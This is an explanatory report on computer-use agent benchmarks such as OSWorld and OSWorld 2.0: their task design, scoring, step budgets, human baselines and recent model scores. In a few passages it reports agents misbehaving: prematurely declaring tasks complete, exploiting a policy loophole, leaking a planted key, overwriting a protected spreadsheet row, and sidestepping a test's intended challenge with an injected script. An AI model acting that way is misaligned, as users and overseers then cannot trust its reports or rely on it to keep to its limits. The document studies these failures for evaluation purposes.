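# Computer-use and browser-agent benchmarks as evidence that AI can sustain office workflows across applications

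## What the benchmarks are asked to show

A computer-use agent is an AI model that, together with its surrounding software, operates a computer by reading the screen or the page and issuing clicks, keystrokes, code or tool calls. Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, sell developers tools for building them. Much of the public evidence on how well the agents work comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. OSWorld covers desktop software, BrowseComp finding facts on the web, and tau2-bench customer service.

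A manager who reads these scores is usually asking the broader question of whether an agent could take over an office workflow. A workflow is a chain of dependent steps, often across several applications, that ends in one usable result. Filing an expense claim is a good example.

### The expense claim

One of the 108 long tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) is an expense claim. The user has attended NeurIPS 2025, an AI research conference, and given a talk at Stanford, and wants the registration, flights and hotel reimbursed. The one-paragraph instruction tells the agent that the receipts should be in the inbox, the bank account will confirm the charges, more material is on the desktop, and an earlier expense report contains the user's personal details. It also tells the agent to follow the reimbursement policy, which is already open. The team built the email,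 bank and expense sites as stand-ins for Gmail, Chase and Oracle Expense.

The agent took 493 steps in the run that the paper traces. It scrolled through the policy until it reached the account codes for each kind of expense (10120 for conference airfare, 10148 for subsistence). Then it turned to the inbox, which held messages from the conference, Cathay Pacific, Stanford and Airbnb. The receipt for four nights in Menlo Park lists a nightly rate, a subtotal of $1,846.00, a service fee, taxes and a total of $2,353.99, and the agent had to pick out the total. At step 139 it opened an old expense report to get the employee number and cost centre, which appear nowhere else. At step 249 it filtered the bank's transactions by travel and found the two flights and two stays to match against the receipts. It wrote a Python script to assemble three attachments, filled in the form, chose an approver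 and submitted the claim at step 492.

The task can also change while the agent is working on it. Mengqi Yuan, one of the project's leaders, gave an example in a talk that Snorkel AI, the benchmark's data partner, wrote up in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). An email notification appears partway through the task, one of the numbers changes, and the agent has to revise its plan. The evidence also contains an inconsistency, which the agent is supposed to ask the user about before submitting.

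### How the agent works

The benchmarks are built on a simple loop. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the original benchmark, defines this loop formally. The agent receives an observation and chooses an action, which moves the computer into a new state, and the agent then receives a new observation. The loop ends when the agent outputs DONE, outputs FAIL because it judges the task impossible, or runs out of steps.

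They call this a partially observable Markov decision process. Partial observability matters for office work because the state includes everything on the computer and in the accounts behind it, while the observation includes only what is in view. In the expense run, the employee number was part of the state from the beginning, but the agent observed it only on opening the old report and had to retain it from then on.

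Observations come in several forms. A screenshot shows what a person would see, and the model has to work out from the image where each button is. An accessibility tree is a structured list of the elements on the screen, the kind that screen readers for blind users rely on. The preprint *OSWorld* (2024) puts raw trees at millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), so the team cut each one down to a table with the type, name, text, position and size of the elements that matter. In a browser, the agent can also get the structure of the page itself, which, according to Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use, the Skills API, and the Files API*, lets it act on a specific field or button instead of a position on the screen. The runs in *OSWORLD 2.0* used screenshots.

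The model replies with an action written as text, such as an instruction to click at certain coordinates, type a string or press keys. It may also write code, as it did for the attachments. A separate program, the harness, sends the model its observations, offers it tools and carries out its actions on the computer. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, describes the harness as "the hands on the keyboard and mouse". One round of observing and acting is a step, although a step can now contain several actions. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, for example, the model might click, type and take a screenshot in one reply. The harness runs these actions in order and stops at the first failure.

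A benchmark score measures a model and its harness together. The same model can do better or worse depending on the input and actions the harness provides. OpenAI, for instance, recommends sending screenshots at full resolution because the model then clicks more accurately.

The agent sees nothing between one screenshot and the next action, a weakness that people at a desk mostly don't have. In the talk, Yuan compared it to a person who closes their eyes to think and opens them to act. If an email arrives in the meantime, the agent finds out only if a later screenshot shows the notification or if it goes back to the inbox. It may also fail to check the results of its own actions. Anthropic warns developers that its model Claude sometimes continues as if an action had worked, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot and check after every step.

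### What turns a task into a test

Anyone can test an agent by giving it an expense claim and watching what it does, but testers can compare agents' scores only if they keep the conditions the same.

Xie and colleagues run each task in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can reset after every attempt. A configuration file sets the starting state by downloading the documents, opening the programs and arranging the windows, often so that the agent comes in partway through somebody's work. For the expense claim, the team also had to fill an inbox, a bank account and an expense system with records whose dates and amounts agree. They host these sites themselves because real ones change their layout and block automated visitors. The original OSWorld still has eight tasks that depend on Google Drive. On the benchmark's website, *OSWorld*, XLANG Lab allows testers to skip these tasks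 because network changes can break the setup.

This control makes the tasks less like real office work. Two people complete each task in *OSWORLD 2.0* from start to finish before it is added, and the team removes any task that stays infeasible or ambiguous. Every expense claim in the benchmark can therefore be filed, whereas in a real office the hotel may never have sent the receipt.

The user is simulated too, by a second model that answers the agent's questions using only a limited set of facts about the task. This lets testers check whether the agent asks questions when it should, without keeping a person available for hundreds of steps.

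The step budget is the maximum number of steps a test allows. It was 15 in the first OSWorld experiments and is 500 in the main results of *OSWORLD 2.0*, so the expense run finished seven steps under the limit. Some limit is necessary because an agent can repeat itself indefinitely at the tester's expense. But a failed attempt may then be either wrong or merely unfinished, and two agents with the same budget may not take the same number of actions, because actions can be batched.

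The checker, usually a script that inspects the computer afterwards, determines whether the attempt succeeded. If the instruction was to delete Amazon's cookies, the script checks the browser's cookie data for any from amazon.com. For a bookkeeping task, it compares the agent's spreadsheet with a correct copy. The agent's own account doesn't determine the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. The outcome to check is whether the reservation exists in the database.

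A single pass-or-fail verdict gives too little detail about a task of 493 steps, so Yuan and colleagues divide each task into checkpoints, about 27 on average, and give some more weight than others. A script can't check some things, such as whether an email suits its context, so a model assesses those with a yes-or-no checklist. The testers can then report the full-completion rate, the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, or the partial score, the average weighted share of checkpoints passed. In the expense run, the agent submitted the claim but made errors in the location for the daily allowance and left a few images out of the attachments. The run got a partial score of 0.76 but counts as a failure in the full-completion rate.

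The checkpoints apply only to the final state, in no fixed order. An agent can reach the correct result by a route nobody anticipated and still get credit, which seems right. It can also make an early mistake and still pass the later checkpoints. A script tests only what its author thought to test. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a request for the shortest walking route, where a driving route passes if the script checks only the waypoints. They audit their tasks for such gaps, and for the opposite fault of marking down good work over harmless differences in format.

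The last element is a human baseline, the success rate or time of people given the same tasks. The baseline for the original OSWorld came from computer science students with basic software skills who had seen neither the tasks nor the programs before. *OSWorld* reports that they succeeded on 72.36% of the tasks and that the median task took them 112 seconds. An agent that scores above 72% has outperformed first-time users, a fairly low bar for a comparison with a clerk who files claims every week.

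For the longer tasks, Yuan and colleagues report only estimates of how long a skilled person would need. Two annotators each gave a range, and the team combined the midpoints. These estimates are a reasonable guide to the length of the tasks, but they don't measure how often a competent employee would pass all 27 or so checkpoints, and I would not assume that one always would.

### Four claims in one question

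The statement that AI can sustain office workflows combines at least four claims, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for all of them. From weakest to strongest, they are that an agent can finish a short task, that it can finish a long one across several applications, that it does so every time, and that an employer would accept the result without redoing it.

For short tasks, the relevant measurement is the success rate on jobs that take a person a few minutes, each with its own checker. In the expense claim, filtering the bank's transactions would be such a job. Failure is quite informative, since an agent that can't filter a list won't get a claim filed. Success is less informative because the agent starts afresh on each short test and never has to find a cost centre at step 139 and enter it correctly at step 290.

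To learn whether an agent can sustain an office workflow across applications, testers need long tasks whose later steps depend on earlier ones, and they should look at the full-completion rate. The research group Epoch AI uses this rate as the headline figure in its charts of OSWorld 2.0 results. The partial score is useful for showing developers how far an agent got before it failed, but it is a poor guide to the value of the work. A claim that earns three quarters of the credit may be worth nearly as much as a perfect one if a colleague can add the missing image in a minute, or nothing if the amount is wrong and the finance office sends it back.

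Neither rate shows whether the agent is reliable if each task was run only once. An agent that completes half the tasks in a benchmark might always succeed on that half and always fail on the rest, in which case a company could assign it only the tasks it can do. Or it might have a 50% chance of succeeding at every task, in which case it couldn't safely be left to do any of them. Distinguishing these cases requires repeated attempts at the same task. The usual statistic is pass^k, the probability that all of k independent attempts succeed. For an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, the probability of three successes in three attempts is about 42%.

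Whether an employer would accept the work is a human judgment, and a scoring script can approximate it only as far as its author foresaw the employer's objections. The script can therefore pass unacceptable work or fail acceptable work. In one *OSWORLD 2.0* run, an agent earned full marks for a software project despite publishing a planted password-like key, which a separate safety check caught. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in tau2-bench as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result.

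The direct way to measure this is to have people who know the job review the finished work, and record how much of it they accept unchanged and how long they spend on the rest. Anthropic calls expert review the gold standard but also lists it as slow and expensive. The result should include the reviewing time, because if someone in finance has to reopen every receipt to check the agent's claim, the company saves little even when the claim is right.

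## OSWorld: short tasks on a Linux desktop

OSWorld is mostly evidence about the weakest of these claims, that an agent can finish a short task. Its 369 tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, and use free programs such as the LibreOffice office suite, the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird email program and the GIMP image editor. XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released OSWorld with several partners in April 2024. The lab released a successor, OSWorld 2.0, in June 2026, but developers have continued to report scores on the original.

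### Duplicating two slides

One task starts with a presentation open in LibreOffice Impress, a PowerPoint equivalent. The instruction is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please."

The agent receives this sentence and a view of the screen, and it replies with Python code that moves the mouse and presses keys. It might click the second-to-last slide in the side panel, hold Shift while clicking the last one, and choose the duplicate command from a menu. It then outputs DONE, ideally after checking the screen again for two new slides.

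The testing software then takes over, and can bring a window to the front and save the file in case the agent left changes unsaved. It copies the presentation out of the virtual machine and compares it with a reference file that already has the extra slides. The agent scores 1 if the files match and normally 0 if they don't, though a few scripts give fractional scores.

Even this request doesn't specify the slide order. If the last two slides are numbers 5 and 6, the finished presentation could end 5, 6, 5, 6 or 5, 5, 6, 6, and most people would accept either. A script that compared the result with a single reference file would fail an agent that chose the other order.

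### What the tasks are like

*OSWorld* takes most of its tasks from forums, video tutorials, how-to sites and other places where people ask for help with computers. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours turning them into tests. Office programs account for 32% of the tasks. *OSWorld* reports that 101 tasks (27%) involve more than one application. Epoch AI later reviewed the benchmark task by task and put the share at about a third. The students had to devise many of the multi-application tasks themselves, because people rarely post questions about several programs at once. Most testers drop the eight Google Drive tasks and run the remaining 361.

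Thirty tasks are impossible, usually because the user asks for a feature that the program doesn't have. The right response is to output FAIL.

The median OSWorld task took people just under two minutes, although a fair number took 15 minutes, perhaps because people were learning an unfamiliar program as they went. The median task needs six actions (clicks, text entries or key presses). One six-action task is to give an image already open in GIMP a green background. Only 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions, and 5% need more than 50. One of the longest, at 104 actions, is to mark a set of multiple-choice English exams and enter the detailed scores in a spreadsheet.

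At launch, the best agent, GPT-4 reading the accessibility tree, completed 12.24% of the tasks, compared with 72.36% for the students who served as the human baseline. The agent's score was weaker than it looks, since answering FAIL to every task would have scored 8% by being right about the thirty impossible ones. No agent completed more than 8% of the tasks that involve several applications, while people did about as well on those as on the rest.

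The 2024 agents also struggled when the screen layout changed. The team chose 28 tasks that one agent completed about half the time, then moved the window, shrank it or opened unrelated programs on top. The agent's success rate fell to between 15% and 37%. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the results are now useful mainly as a baseline for measuring progress.

### The repair of July 2025

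Fifteen months after OSWorld's launch, about ten people spent roughly two months working through more than 300 reported problems with the benchmark. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of them.

Many of the problems came from changes to websites. Shopping sites had begun to block the agents as robots, and a speed-testing site had removed the export button that one task depended on. Other problems were in the original tasks. One task asked the agent to join two data files without specifying what to do with the second header row, and another asked for double spacing in two paragraphs without mentioning the empty line between them. The scripts could therefore fail an agent for a reasonable choice. The team had also labelled changing a code editor's background as impossible, but agents then found an extension that did it.

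The team mostly changed the scripts and tried to leave the instructions alone, to keep new scores comparable with old ones. If a task had several reasonable answers, the team accepted them all. It also replaced some websites, extended booking dates and marked tasks that outside changes could still break. Finally, it moved the tests to Amazon's cloud service, where up to 50 virtual machines can run at once. Before that, the speed of a tester's computer could affect the score, because a slow machine might still be opening a document when the setup commands arrived.

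Testers had been correcting tasks privately, and some had made changes that raised their scores. To verify a result, XLANG Lab now runs the agent itself or accepts records of runs from institutions it trusts. The best system at the time of the repair, CoACT-1, scored 60.76%.

The repair makes long-term comparisons harder. According to Epoch AI, it changed most of the instructions, and the team has since changed about another 10%. Some of the rise in scores must therefore come from tasks that became clearer or newly possible. Step budgets have also grown, from 15 to as many as 100 in most recent runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps and 62.9% with 100. But neither change can explain most of the rise since 2024. Before the repair, first-time users completed 72% of the tasks, so at most 28% can have been impossible, and 15 steps were enough for most tasks.

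### Current scores

The *OSWorld* website distinguishes single models from agentic frameworks, which combine one or more models in a structured process. Typically, one model plans and another finds where on the screen to click. This distinction matters to buyers because a company that licenses only the model doesn't get the rest of the system.

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results dated 7 August 2026, has a multi-part system in first place and a single model in second. These are some of the leading entries, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 added for comparison:

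| System | Type | Score | Date of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Indeed Agent | Multi-part, can run code | 90.2% | July 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Single model | 86.0% | August 2026 |
| Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | Multi-part, can run code | 83.6% | May 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Single model | 83.4% | August 2026 |
| Pointer Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Multi-part, can run code | 81.5% | May 2026 |
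| Muse Spark 1.1 | Single model | 80.7% | July 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single model | 72.1% | March 2026 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about nine points higher with Pointer's software than it did alone. Anthropic reports 78.5% for the same model on its own revised harness, so some of that gain is available without another company's product.

Developers' own figures for their best single models are close to the verified ones. Steel.dev's *OSWorld* leaderboard, last updated on 11 October 2026, ranks Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max first at 86.1% and lists Claude Fable 5 at 85.0%, an average of five runs.

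In December 2025, Agent S3 became the first multi-part system to pass the human baseline, scoring 72.6%. It made ten attempts at each task and chose among them, but a version limited to one attempt averaged 66.0%. The first single models to pass the baseline were Kimi K2.6 and Holo3, in April 2026.

When XLANG Lab published the repaired tasks, it still used the students' 2024 result as the human baseline. The students had worked with the ambiguous instructions and faulty scripts, so people would presumably do better on the current version.

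### Skills other than clicking

Epoch AI found in its review of OSWorld that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, the window in which a user types commands. In one of these, LibreOffice Writer has frozen and the user asks the agent to close it from the command line. One reviewer sorted every task by what it requires, and a second checked a random sample.

In a further 30% of tasks, the agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and short Python programs. One task asks it to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but a model can write a few lines of code to edit the file. Models with code tools scored considerably higher on the official leaderboard than those that only clicked. Some models without these tools installed the software they needed anyway. The reviewers saw Claude Sonnet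 4 do this in a task about collecting contact details in a table.

Using a script to fill in spreadsheet cells is acceptable office work, but it affects which workflows the score is relevant to. Almost half of OSWorld is directly relevant to work on files that an agent can open and edit. An expense system that exists only as a web form leaves far less room for scripting, and a model's score may come largely from tasks where scripting was possible.

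Interpreting the request is often the hardest part. In one task, the user wants the first text box aligned right on slide 3, centred on slide 4 and aligned left on slide 5. That could mean moving the box or moving the text within it. On two of the slides the boxes are also grouped, so it's unclear which is first. One reviewer considered the task hopelessly ambiguous, while the other correctly guessed that it meant aligning the text in the top box. The reviewers noticed that people who knew the conventions of slides or code were less bothered by such instructions.

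Some vagueness is realistic, since managers give vague instructions too, but an employee can ask which alignment the manager meant. An agent in OSWorld has nobody to ask, so a failure on such a task may show only that the agent made a different reasonable guess.

About 10% of the tasks have serious errors. The faults run in both directions:

- One task asks for the median price in a table, and the reviewers calculated 25.27 where the reference answer is 24.93. An agent that gets the sum right fails.
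- In a car rental task the user gives only dates, but the script also requires a pick-up time of noon.
- A user whose spreadsheet is magnified to 260% asks the agent to zoom out a little. The script accepts any reduction, including one to an unreadable 10%.

Such faults are common in this field. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, found that 15.3% of the failure verdicts sampled from five benchmarks were wrong.

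About another 10% of the tasks rely on live websites. In a task to find the cheapest hotel in New York for next weekend, the script looked for elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page structure, so a redesign of the site would make the task unsolvable. The review was written when the best scores were just under 70%, and XLANG Lab has kept correcting tasks, so the proportion of faulty ones may now be lower.

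### Steps and minutes

OSWorld scores a success the same whether it took one minute or forty. For *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025), which measures efficiency, two graduate students worked out by hand the shortest sequence of actions for each of the 369 tasks and checked that it passed. The average length ranges from 4.6 actions for GIMP to 13.6 for the spreadsheet program. The spreadsheet average drops to 5.9 if actions the agent can perform from one view of the screen, such as clicking a field, typing and pressing Enter, count as one step.

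They then compared these sequences with the published runs of 16 agents. The leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. To combine success and efficiency in one score, the team multiplied each success by the ratio of necessary steps to steps taken, so a six-step task completed in twelve steps counts as half a success. On the strictest version, which assumes that actions are grouped wherever possible, the score of Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 fell from 41.4% to 17.4%. UI-TARS-1.5 had a higher ordinary score, 42.5%, but its score fell further, to 14.3%.

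The delays were worse than one would expect from the step counts. The team timed Agent S2, this time using GPT-4.1, on 37 tasks. It needed 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which should take a person less than 30 seconds. Setting up a user account with access to a single folder took it over 40 minutes and all 50 of its permitted steps. Between 75% and 94% of the time went on calls to the model to plan the next action and reflect on the last one, while clicking and typing took hardly any. Each call included the history of the task so far, so late steps could take three times as long as early ones.

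That last finding is a bad sign for long workflows, where most steps come late. But the timings are from 2025, and agents have become much faster. OpenAI estimates from simulations that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, down from about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agent S2 had needed as long for one user account. Whether 40 minutes is acceptable depends on the job. The time doesn't matter for a claim processed overnight, but someone waiting for a paragraph to be double-spaced will do it themselves.

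### What a score of 85 or 90% supports

A single model that scores 86% on OSWorld can usually do a short, self-contained job in ordinary desktop software when the right file or program is ready for it. Almost no agent could do this in 2024. This ability probably extends beyond Linux, since developers have good reason to train their models on Windows and Microsoft Office too. Epoch AI suspects that OSWorld scores may even understate models' ability with these more popular programs.

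OSWorld is at or near saturation, meaning that scores are so close to the practical ceiling that they no longer separate better agents from worse. The difference between 86.0% and 90.2% is about 15 of the 361 tasks, while a 10% error rate in the benchmark would mean about 36 faulty tasks. Both scores also come from single runs, and when Agent S3's developers repeated a run ten times, the results had a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

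The human baseline is a poor guide to longer work because the students who set it were also doing two-minute tasks. An agent can also score well overall while failing many of the tasks that involve several applications. An agent at 86% fails about 50 tasks, and if all of those were among the roughly 100 that involve more than one application, it would complete only about half of that group.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test, with new tasks in which each subgoal depends on the one before. Its tasks average 9.2 subgoals and 3.45 applications, while OSWorld tasks average 1.34 applications and most have a single subgoal. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro and 83.4% on OSWorld.

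The drop is smaller than it would be if the agent had an independent 83.4% chance at each subgoal. It would then complete nine in a row only about a fifth of the time. One plausible explanation is that many OSWorld failures come from particular tasks that are faulty, ambiguous or unusually hard, and few from a constant risk of error. The comparison is loose, though, because a model judges the results in OSWorld-Pro, while a script judges them in OSWorld.

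A task with nine dependent subgoals is still much smaller than the 493-step expense claim. On such long workflows, according to the abstract of *OSWorld2.0*, agents lose track of constraints, miss information that arrives partway through, guess when they could ask, and skip checks. The abstract contrasts these failures with trouble with basic screen control, which is most of what OSWorld measures.

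## OSWorld 2.0: workflows that take a person an hour or more

XLANG Lab built OSWorld 2.0 because the best agents were passing 80% on the original OSWorld while still doing much worse on real work. The new benchmark has 108 tasks. The lab estimates that the median task would take a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original. It also estimates that 69.6% of the new tasks would take more than an hour. At launch in June 2026, the best agent finished about a fifth of the 108 tasks.

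### Where the tasks come from

A small group of lab-trained annotators created about 90% of the tasks. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, annotators first learned a field from YouTube tutorials, manuals and practice with the software. They then drafted a task from Reddit discussions, tutorials or their own work, made the input files, set up the environment and wrote the scoring script. A second annotator checked each draft for feasibility and ambiguity.

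The other sources of tasks contributed little. Interviews with practitioners produced good ideas but took too much effort to do in large numbers, and questionnaire respondents rarely supplied missing context when the team followed up. A language model could propose tasks quickly, but it tended to string unrelated operations together and invent unrealistic documents. Most of the benchmark is therefore an informed outsider's version of professional work. It is a reasonable test of whether an agent can manage a long job, but a weaker guide to how the agent would perform in a particular accounts department.

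The mix of subjects also affects how well the headline score measures office work. Research, education and creative production make up more than 40% of the tasks, so the average combines results on purchase orders with results on video edits and mechanical drawings. Fourteen tasks require email, 11 require team chat and 10 require the LibreOffice spreadsheet. The expense system and the customer database each appear in one task.

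Judged only by their instructions and set-up, 64.8% of the tasks need two or more applications or services. Counting programs that agents chose to open, such as a code editor, raises the share to 75.9%. The 38 or so tasks that need only one application can be just as demanding. One requires the agent to rebuild a bracket in the design program FreeCAD from an engineering drawing. The run that the paper traces took 202 steps and earned a partial score of 0.35.

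### Messages and questions midway

The lab built and hosts 31 websites for the tasks, including an email service, a bank, a team chat and portals for insurance claims and visas. Because it controls these sites, it can send the agent a message in the middle of a task.

In the purchase-order task, the agent works for an accountant who has to fill in a form using requests from several teams. The manager has posted budget limits and approved suppliers in the team chat. While the agent is reading the requests, the manager posts another message allowing an exception for the marketing team's camera. A later message raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. An agent that reads the chat only at the start can fail even if it fills in every line correctly under the old rules.

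Other tasks can't be finished properly without asking the simulated user. In a visa application, the bank certificate on file shows $12,000, but the student needs $18,000 to cover the programme. In the run the paper describes, the agent completed nine questionnaires, noticed the shortfall and asked for a new certificate before signing. The replacement file had the same account number and deposit date as the old one and sat in a hidden folder under a random name, so the agent asked about the file too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user, and in a test of 20 tasks, human reviewers judged all of its replies reasonable.

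Changes midway through a task and the need to ask the user are among the most office-like features of the benchmark, but they are rare. Ten of the 108 tasks change midway and six depend on asking the user, so an agent that failed all of them would lose at most 16 tasks.

### Partial score and full completion

Suppose an agent must enter a supplier's invoice in the accounts and email the supplier the payment date. The task might have four checkpoints: the right supplier (10% of the credit), the right amount (50%), the invoice attached (20%) and an email with the right date (20%). An agent that does everything except attach the invoice gets a partial score of 0.8, but the task counts as a failure in the full-completion rate.

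Average partial score and full-completion rate can rank agents in opposite orders. On a hypothetical benchmark with two tasks, an agent that scores 0.8 on both has an average partial score of 80% and a full-completion rate of zero. Another agent that completes one task and earns no credit on the other scores 50% on both measures.

The benchmark's tasks have about 27 checkpoints each. In the *OSWORLD 2.0* talk, Yuan explained that each checkpoint's weight reflects both its importance and its difficulty, so entering a name correctly might earn very little. Scripts award most of the credit, and a model judges the remaining 11.5%, though never more than half of any one task. The team compared several possible judges with human annotators on 20 tasks and chose Claude Sonnet 4.6, which agreed with the annotators on 98.5% of the checkpoints.

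Before a task entered the benchmark, a coding agent wrote tests for the task's scoring script, and several leading agents attempted the task so that the team could look for solutions it hadn't foreseen. Some faults got through these checks. In one run of a visa task, Claude Opus 4.7 handled the shortfall and submitted the application, but the scoring script withheld credit because of how it compared formats.

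### The launch results

These are the main results at 500 steps, with averages per task. In the batched runs, a model could issue several tool calls, such as clicks or keystrokes, in one step:

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Steps | Tool calls | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | 482 | 224,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | 597 | 150,000 |
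| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95 | 150 | 37,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | 191 | 260,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | 318 | 151,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 | 253 | 186,000 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 327 | 327 | 71,000 |

On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 finished about 22 tasks, while GPT-5.5 finished 14 and produced a sixth as much output. The leading models in this group scored between 79% and 83% on the original OSWorld.

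GPT-5.5 and the batched version of Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score, but Opus finished about six more tasks. With 108 tasks, a completion rate near 20% has a sampling error of about four points, so the order of the top few entries is uncertain. Chance is less likely to explain the gap between those entries and MiniMax M3.

GPT-5.5 finished about 13% of the tasks whether its budget was 150, 300 or 500 steps, because it usually stopped before reaching the limit. In the team's analysis of the runs, it ran short of steps or time in one task out of 108, but in 90 it stopped or declared the work complete too early. Opus 4.7 ran short in 26 and stopped too early in 86, with some runs in both groups. A larger budget might therefore have helped Opus a little, but the agents had given up on most of the unfinished work or wrongly declared it complete.

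### Success by length of task

The team sorted the tasks by the estimated time a skilled person would need. It published the breakdown for four models, which don't include Opus 4.8:

| Estimated human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
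| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the two strongest models, most of the drop in completion rate comes on tasks longer than 137 minutes. GPT-5.5 finished 14 of the 70 shorter tasks and one of the 38 longer ones, and the figures for Opus 4.7 are nearly the same. Among the shorter tasks, the completion rate declines gently with length, and part of that decline could be chance. The zeros in the last row are not conclusive, because an agent with a true success rate of 10% would fail all 17 tasks about one time in six. Partial scores stayed high even on the longest tasks, so the agents were doing much of the work without completing it.

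Task length can't fully explain the failures, since every model failed at least three times out of four even on the shortest group of tasks. Only nine tasks are estimated to take a person less than half an hour, and the agents' average partial score was above 0.7 on just one of them and below 0.3 on four.

One such obstacle is a pop-up advertisement that drifts around a hotel-booking page. A person closes it without thinking. The agent finds the close button in its screenshot and works out where to click, but by then the pop-up has moved, and more reasoning makes the delay longer.

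### Where the agents went wrong

*OSWORLD 2.0* sorts the difficulties into ten types of challenge. A task can have several:

| Challenge | Tasks | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-source reasoning | 46 | Reconcile facts from separate places, such as an email and a bank record |
| Visual-spatial precision | 45 | Get positions, shapes or timing exactly right |
| Implicit-state inference | 43 | Find necessary information that the instruction doesn't give |
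| Multi-item state tracking | 43 | Keep many rows, records or events correct together |
| Conflict disambiguation | 39 | Decide which of several contradictory sources to trust |
| Multimodal editing | 30 | Edit images, video, audio or 3D models |
| Tutorial following | 22 | Work from a guide, a video or an earlier example |
| Dynamic environment | 10 | Revise the plan when new information arrives |
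| Streaming interaction | 6 | Act on a screen that keeps changing |
| Proactive interaction | 6 | Notice a gap and ask the user about it |

An agent may fail a task for reasons unrelated to the challenges listed for that task. The team therefore examined the runs of Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 and labelled each challenge in each run. A challenge was "handled" if the agent reached it and dealt with it, "blocked" if the agent reached it and failed because of it, and "untested" if the agent never reached it, failed for another reason or found a way around it. GPT-5.5, for example, passed a task based on Chrome's dinosaur game by injecting a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys. The task counts as a success, but the challenge is labelled "untested" because the agent never had to react to a moving screen through screenshots.

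The team concludes from this analysis that all the agents are weak at finding and keeping track of hidden or changing information. The raw scores don't show this clearly. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each completed three of the ten tasks that change midway, a success rate more than double their overall rates. Opus 4.7's lowest partial scores were on moving screens, tutorials and visual precision. The conclusion rests mainly on the labels and the individual runs, which are more persuasive.

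In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Opus 4.7 left the protected row alone but missed a late approval for Salesforce software. Either result might look finished to someone who hadn't followed the chat. OSWorld 2.0 also reports that agents often keep earlier details only in their compressed reasoning, so a figure from the start of the task may be lost by the time the agent needs to enter it.

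GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, direct calls to software and file edits. Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these methods and the screen, with roughly 37% on each. Code is fast when the answer is a set of values in a file, but it works less well when the user needs something other people can edit in the original program. When asked to build an animated presentation from a tutorial, GPT-5.5 produced a series of rendered pictures instead of the editable slide objects the user needed. Opus 4.7 worked more through the program's visible interface, but was more likely to keep searching and correcting without reaching the right result.

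What appears on screen can also conflict with the page's code. Yuan described a task in which the agent has to buy two adjacent concert seats. The seats look adjacent on the seating plan, but their numbers in the code aren't consecutive, and the agent has to decide which to rely on.

All the models spent less than 7% of their effort on recovery (getting out of trouble) and repair (correcting earlier mistakes). The team measured this by dividing the runs into blocks of five steps and classifying the activity in each. Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair. The models spent more on checking results, 9.8% on average.

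A low figure for repair is ambiguous, because agents can't repair mistakes they haven't noticed, and some mistakes take only a moment to fix. But in about 85% of the runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the result was plausible or partly complete but wrong in some detail, such as a value, a selected item or the format. Many of these results were worth checking again before the agent stopped. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) examined 619 failed runs by six agents, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on MyPCBench, a benchmark built around one person's computer. In at least 180 of those runs, the agent continued for at least 25 steps after the mistake that decided the outcome.

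The behaviour figures for OSWorld 2.0 also have a weakness, because GPT-5.5 assigned the labels from written reports of the runs, including its own runs, before people checked them. One label casts some doubt on the scores. In 43% of GPT-5.5's runs and 40% of Opus 4.7's, the failure plausibly involved a mismatch between what the agent did and what the testing system recorded, for instance because a session had gone stale. A run with this label can also contain a genuine error by the agent, so the share of runs scored wrongly must be smaller, but the benchmark probably caused some of the failures at launch.

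### Do newer models fail in the same ways?

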